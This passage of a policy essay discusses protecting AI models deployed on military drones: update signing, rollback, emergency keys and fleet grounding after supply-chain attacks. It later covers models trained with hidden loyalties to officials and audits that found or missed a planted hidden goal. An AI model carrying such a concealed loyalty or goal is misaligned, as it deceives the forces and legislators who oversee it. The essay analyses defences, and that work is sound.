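Refusing lower numbers also prevents rollback, in which an enemy reinstalls an older model with a known weakness, for example against a certain kind of camouflage. If a new model turns out to be worse, the force can still return to the old one by signing its weights again under a higher number. The makers of cPGuard also used a higher number for their clean release, replacing the attacker's fake versions, which went up to 5.88.19, with 5.88.26. An attacker might try to block such a release by giving a malicious one the highest number the device can store. TUF deals with a version of this trick by having devices discard the stored numbers for the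 snapshot and timestamp roles when the supplier replaces those roles' keys.

### Secrecy and urgent updates

Outsiders noticed most of the attacks in the first table, but few outsiders can examine a secret model. Nobody will upload it to VirusTotal or ask about it on Reddit. Secrecy hinders some defences more than others. Allies can witness a log without learning much about the model, because the log needs only hashes. A rebuild needs the weights and calibration file, so the force has to find a laboratory that it trusts with them and that is independent of the contractor. Few countries have many such laboratories, and these may share staff and tools.

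Every defence that takes time is harder to justify in an emergency. OPSShield, the maker of cPGuard, said its attacker went from the first probe to the fake update in about ten hours, and attributed such speed to AI tools. If an enemy finds a way to blind the drones, nobody will want to wait until the end of the month for a rollout to finish. But if an emergency procedure skips the checks, an attacker would try to trigger it first.

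The armed force could give the emergency key less power instead of fewer safeguards. It might allow its holder to withdraw a release or return the fleet to the previous approved model, but not to approve new weights. A thief could then do some damage by forcing the drones back one version, but much less than by installing any model they chose. New weights would still need the full set of signatures, although the signers could agree in advance to work through the night.

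### When one release reaches the whole fleet

The Bundeswehr grounded all its Quantum Systems drones while it investigated the file on its servers. 24 Kanal's *Німецький виробник дронів для ЗСУ зазнав кібератаки* (2026) describes the grounding as a precaution and reports that German military counterintelligence and two civilian security agencies joined the investigation. The drones were flying again by 13 November. Antipov notes that no other customer had suspended flights, although Quantum Systems also supplies the Spanish and Dutch forces. *Hackers slipped malware into a German drone maker's software update* (Udinmwen, 2026) lists Ukraine among the users of QBase updates.

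Grounding the fleet was reasonable, since QBase controls flights and the Bundeswehr didn't yet know what the file did. But the attackers still took a whole type of drone out of service without any confirmed infection of an aircraft. A force that keeps part of its fleet on the previous release, with a separately prepared copy of the planning software, would still have drones to fly. It would also have to maintain both versions and train people on them.

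A Russian case from July 2025 is weaker evidence, because the attackers appear to have cut off a supply of updates rather than poisoned the firmware. Hackers broke into the servers that distribute "1001", firmware that adapts consumer drones for the war in Ukraine, displayed false messages on operators' terminals and disabled the system, according to The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones*. SC Media's *Cyberattack compromises Russian war drone firmware developer* puts the number of drones with the firmware at almost 200,000. The account comes from the developers, who said the attackers had not altered the firmware. An analysis from Tufts University adds that the developers checked the firmware installed in the week before the attack and found no changes. The developers had an obvious reason to reassure their users, but nobody has produced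 evidence that contradicts them.

### When the authorised signer orders the harmful change

All these defences assume that the people entitled to sign want a sound model. If a senior official told the contractor to train the headquarters model to play down any intelligence that would incriminate that official, the contractor's key would still be safe, the build would be clean, and the log would contain exactly the release everyone expected. A rule requiring three signatures out of five would not stop this if all five signers take orders from that official.

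*Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a paper from the US think tank Foundation for American Innovation, points out that the bodies that could test advanced models for the US government, such as the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, all belong to the executive branch. They have good reason to check a model for loyalty to a foreign state or to the company that made it, but no such reason to check for loyalty to the executive itself.

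The executive also has power over the companies. It awards their contracts, including four from the Pentagon in 2025 worth up to $200 million each, grants or withholds export licences for the chips they need, and enforces competition law. An official may not have to ask for a biased model, since companies that depend on a regulator learn to anticipate what it wants. FAI adds that the access an evaluator needs to check a model can also be used to influence how it behaves.

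FAI therefore wants Congress to set up an evaluator outside the executive branch, either in the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which answers to Congress, or in a new body. In another version of the essay, Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman also suggest reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, a former congressional agency. The evaluator would have a legal right to test the models that government uses and would report to Congress and, where possible, to the public.

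An evaluator of this kind could report a bad model but not keep it off a drone. An outside body could block the model if it held one of the signing keys and no new weights could run without its signature. Withholding the signature would stop the installation even if a report would have arrived too late or disappeared into a classified file. This would also protect the contractor's staff, who could answer an official's improper order by pointing out that the release also needs a signature from someone the official doesn't control.

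Commanders would object that an outsider who takes three weeks to sign could lead to deaths, and that wars go badly when responsibility is divided. Armed forces value unity of command, the principle that one commander has authority over a force and answers for what it does. A body outside the chain of command that could refuse a model would share that authority but not the blame for a lost battle. In the United States, a binding GAO veto over military software would probably also conflict with *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), in which the Supreme Court held that Congress could not give executive powers to the head of the GAO because Congress can remove that official. Inspections and reports would be legally safer.

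The objection about speed is easier to meet. The outside signature could apply only to new weights, leaving commanders free to change settings within the tested limits or return to an earlier release. It could also have a deadline of, say, 72 hours, after which the force could install the model without the signature, but the log would record that it was missing and the legislature would be notified. The outside body could then delay an installation and draw attention to it but not block it, which would also reduce the conflict with unity of command. An official determined to misuse the model could still install it, but could not hide the missing signature from the legislature.

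The outside body would need much more than a copy of the finished model. FAI cites an experiment in which teams of auditors looked for a hidden goal researchers had planted in a model. Those with the weights and training data found it, but the team that could only question the model did not. Existing methods still miss many backdoors, so FAI goes too far in suggesting that outside audits would let a company truthfully say that nobody could insert a loyalty undetected. But an official who orders a loyalty inserted has to tell somebody to do it. An outside signer with access to the contractor's training records and the right to question its staff in private might find that order even if no test of the weights could find the loyalty.
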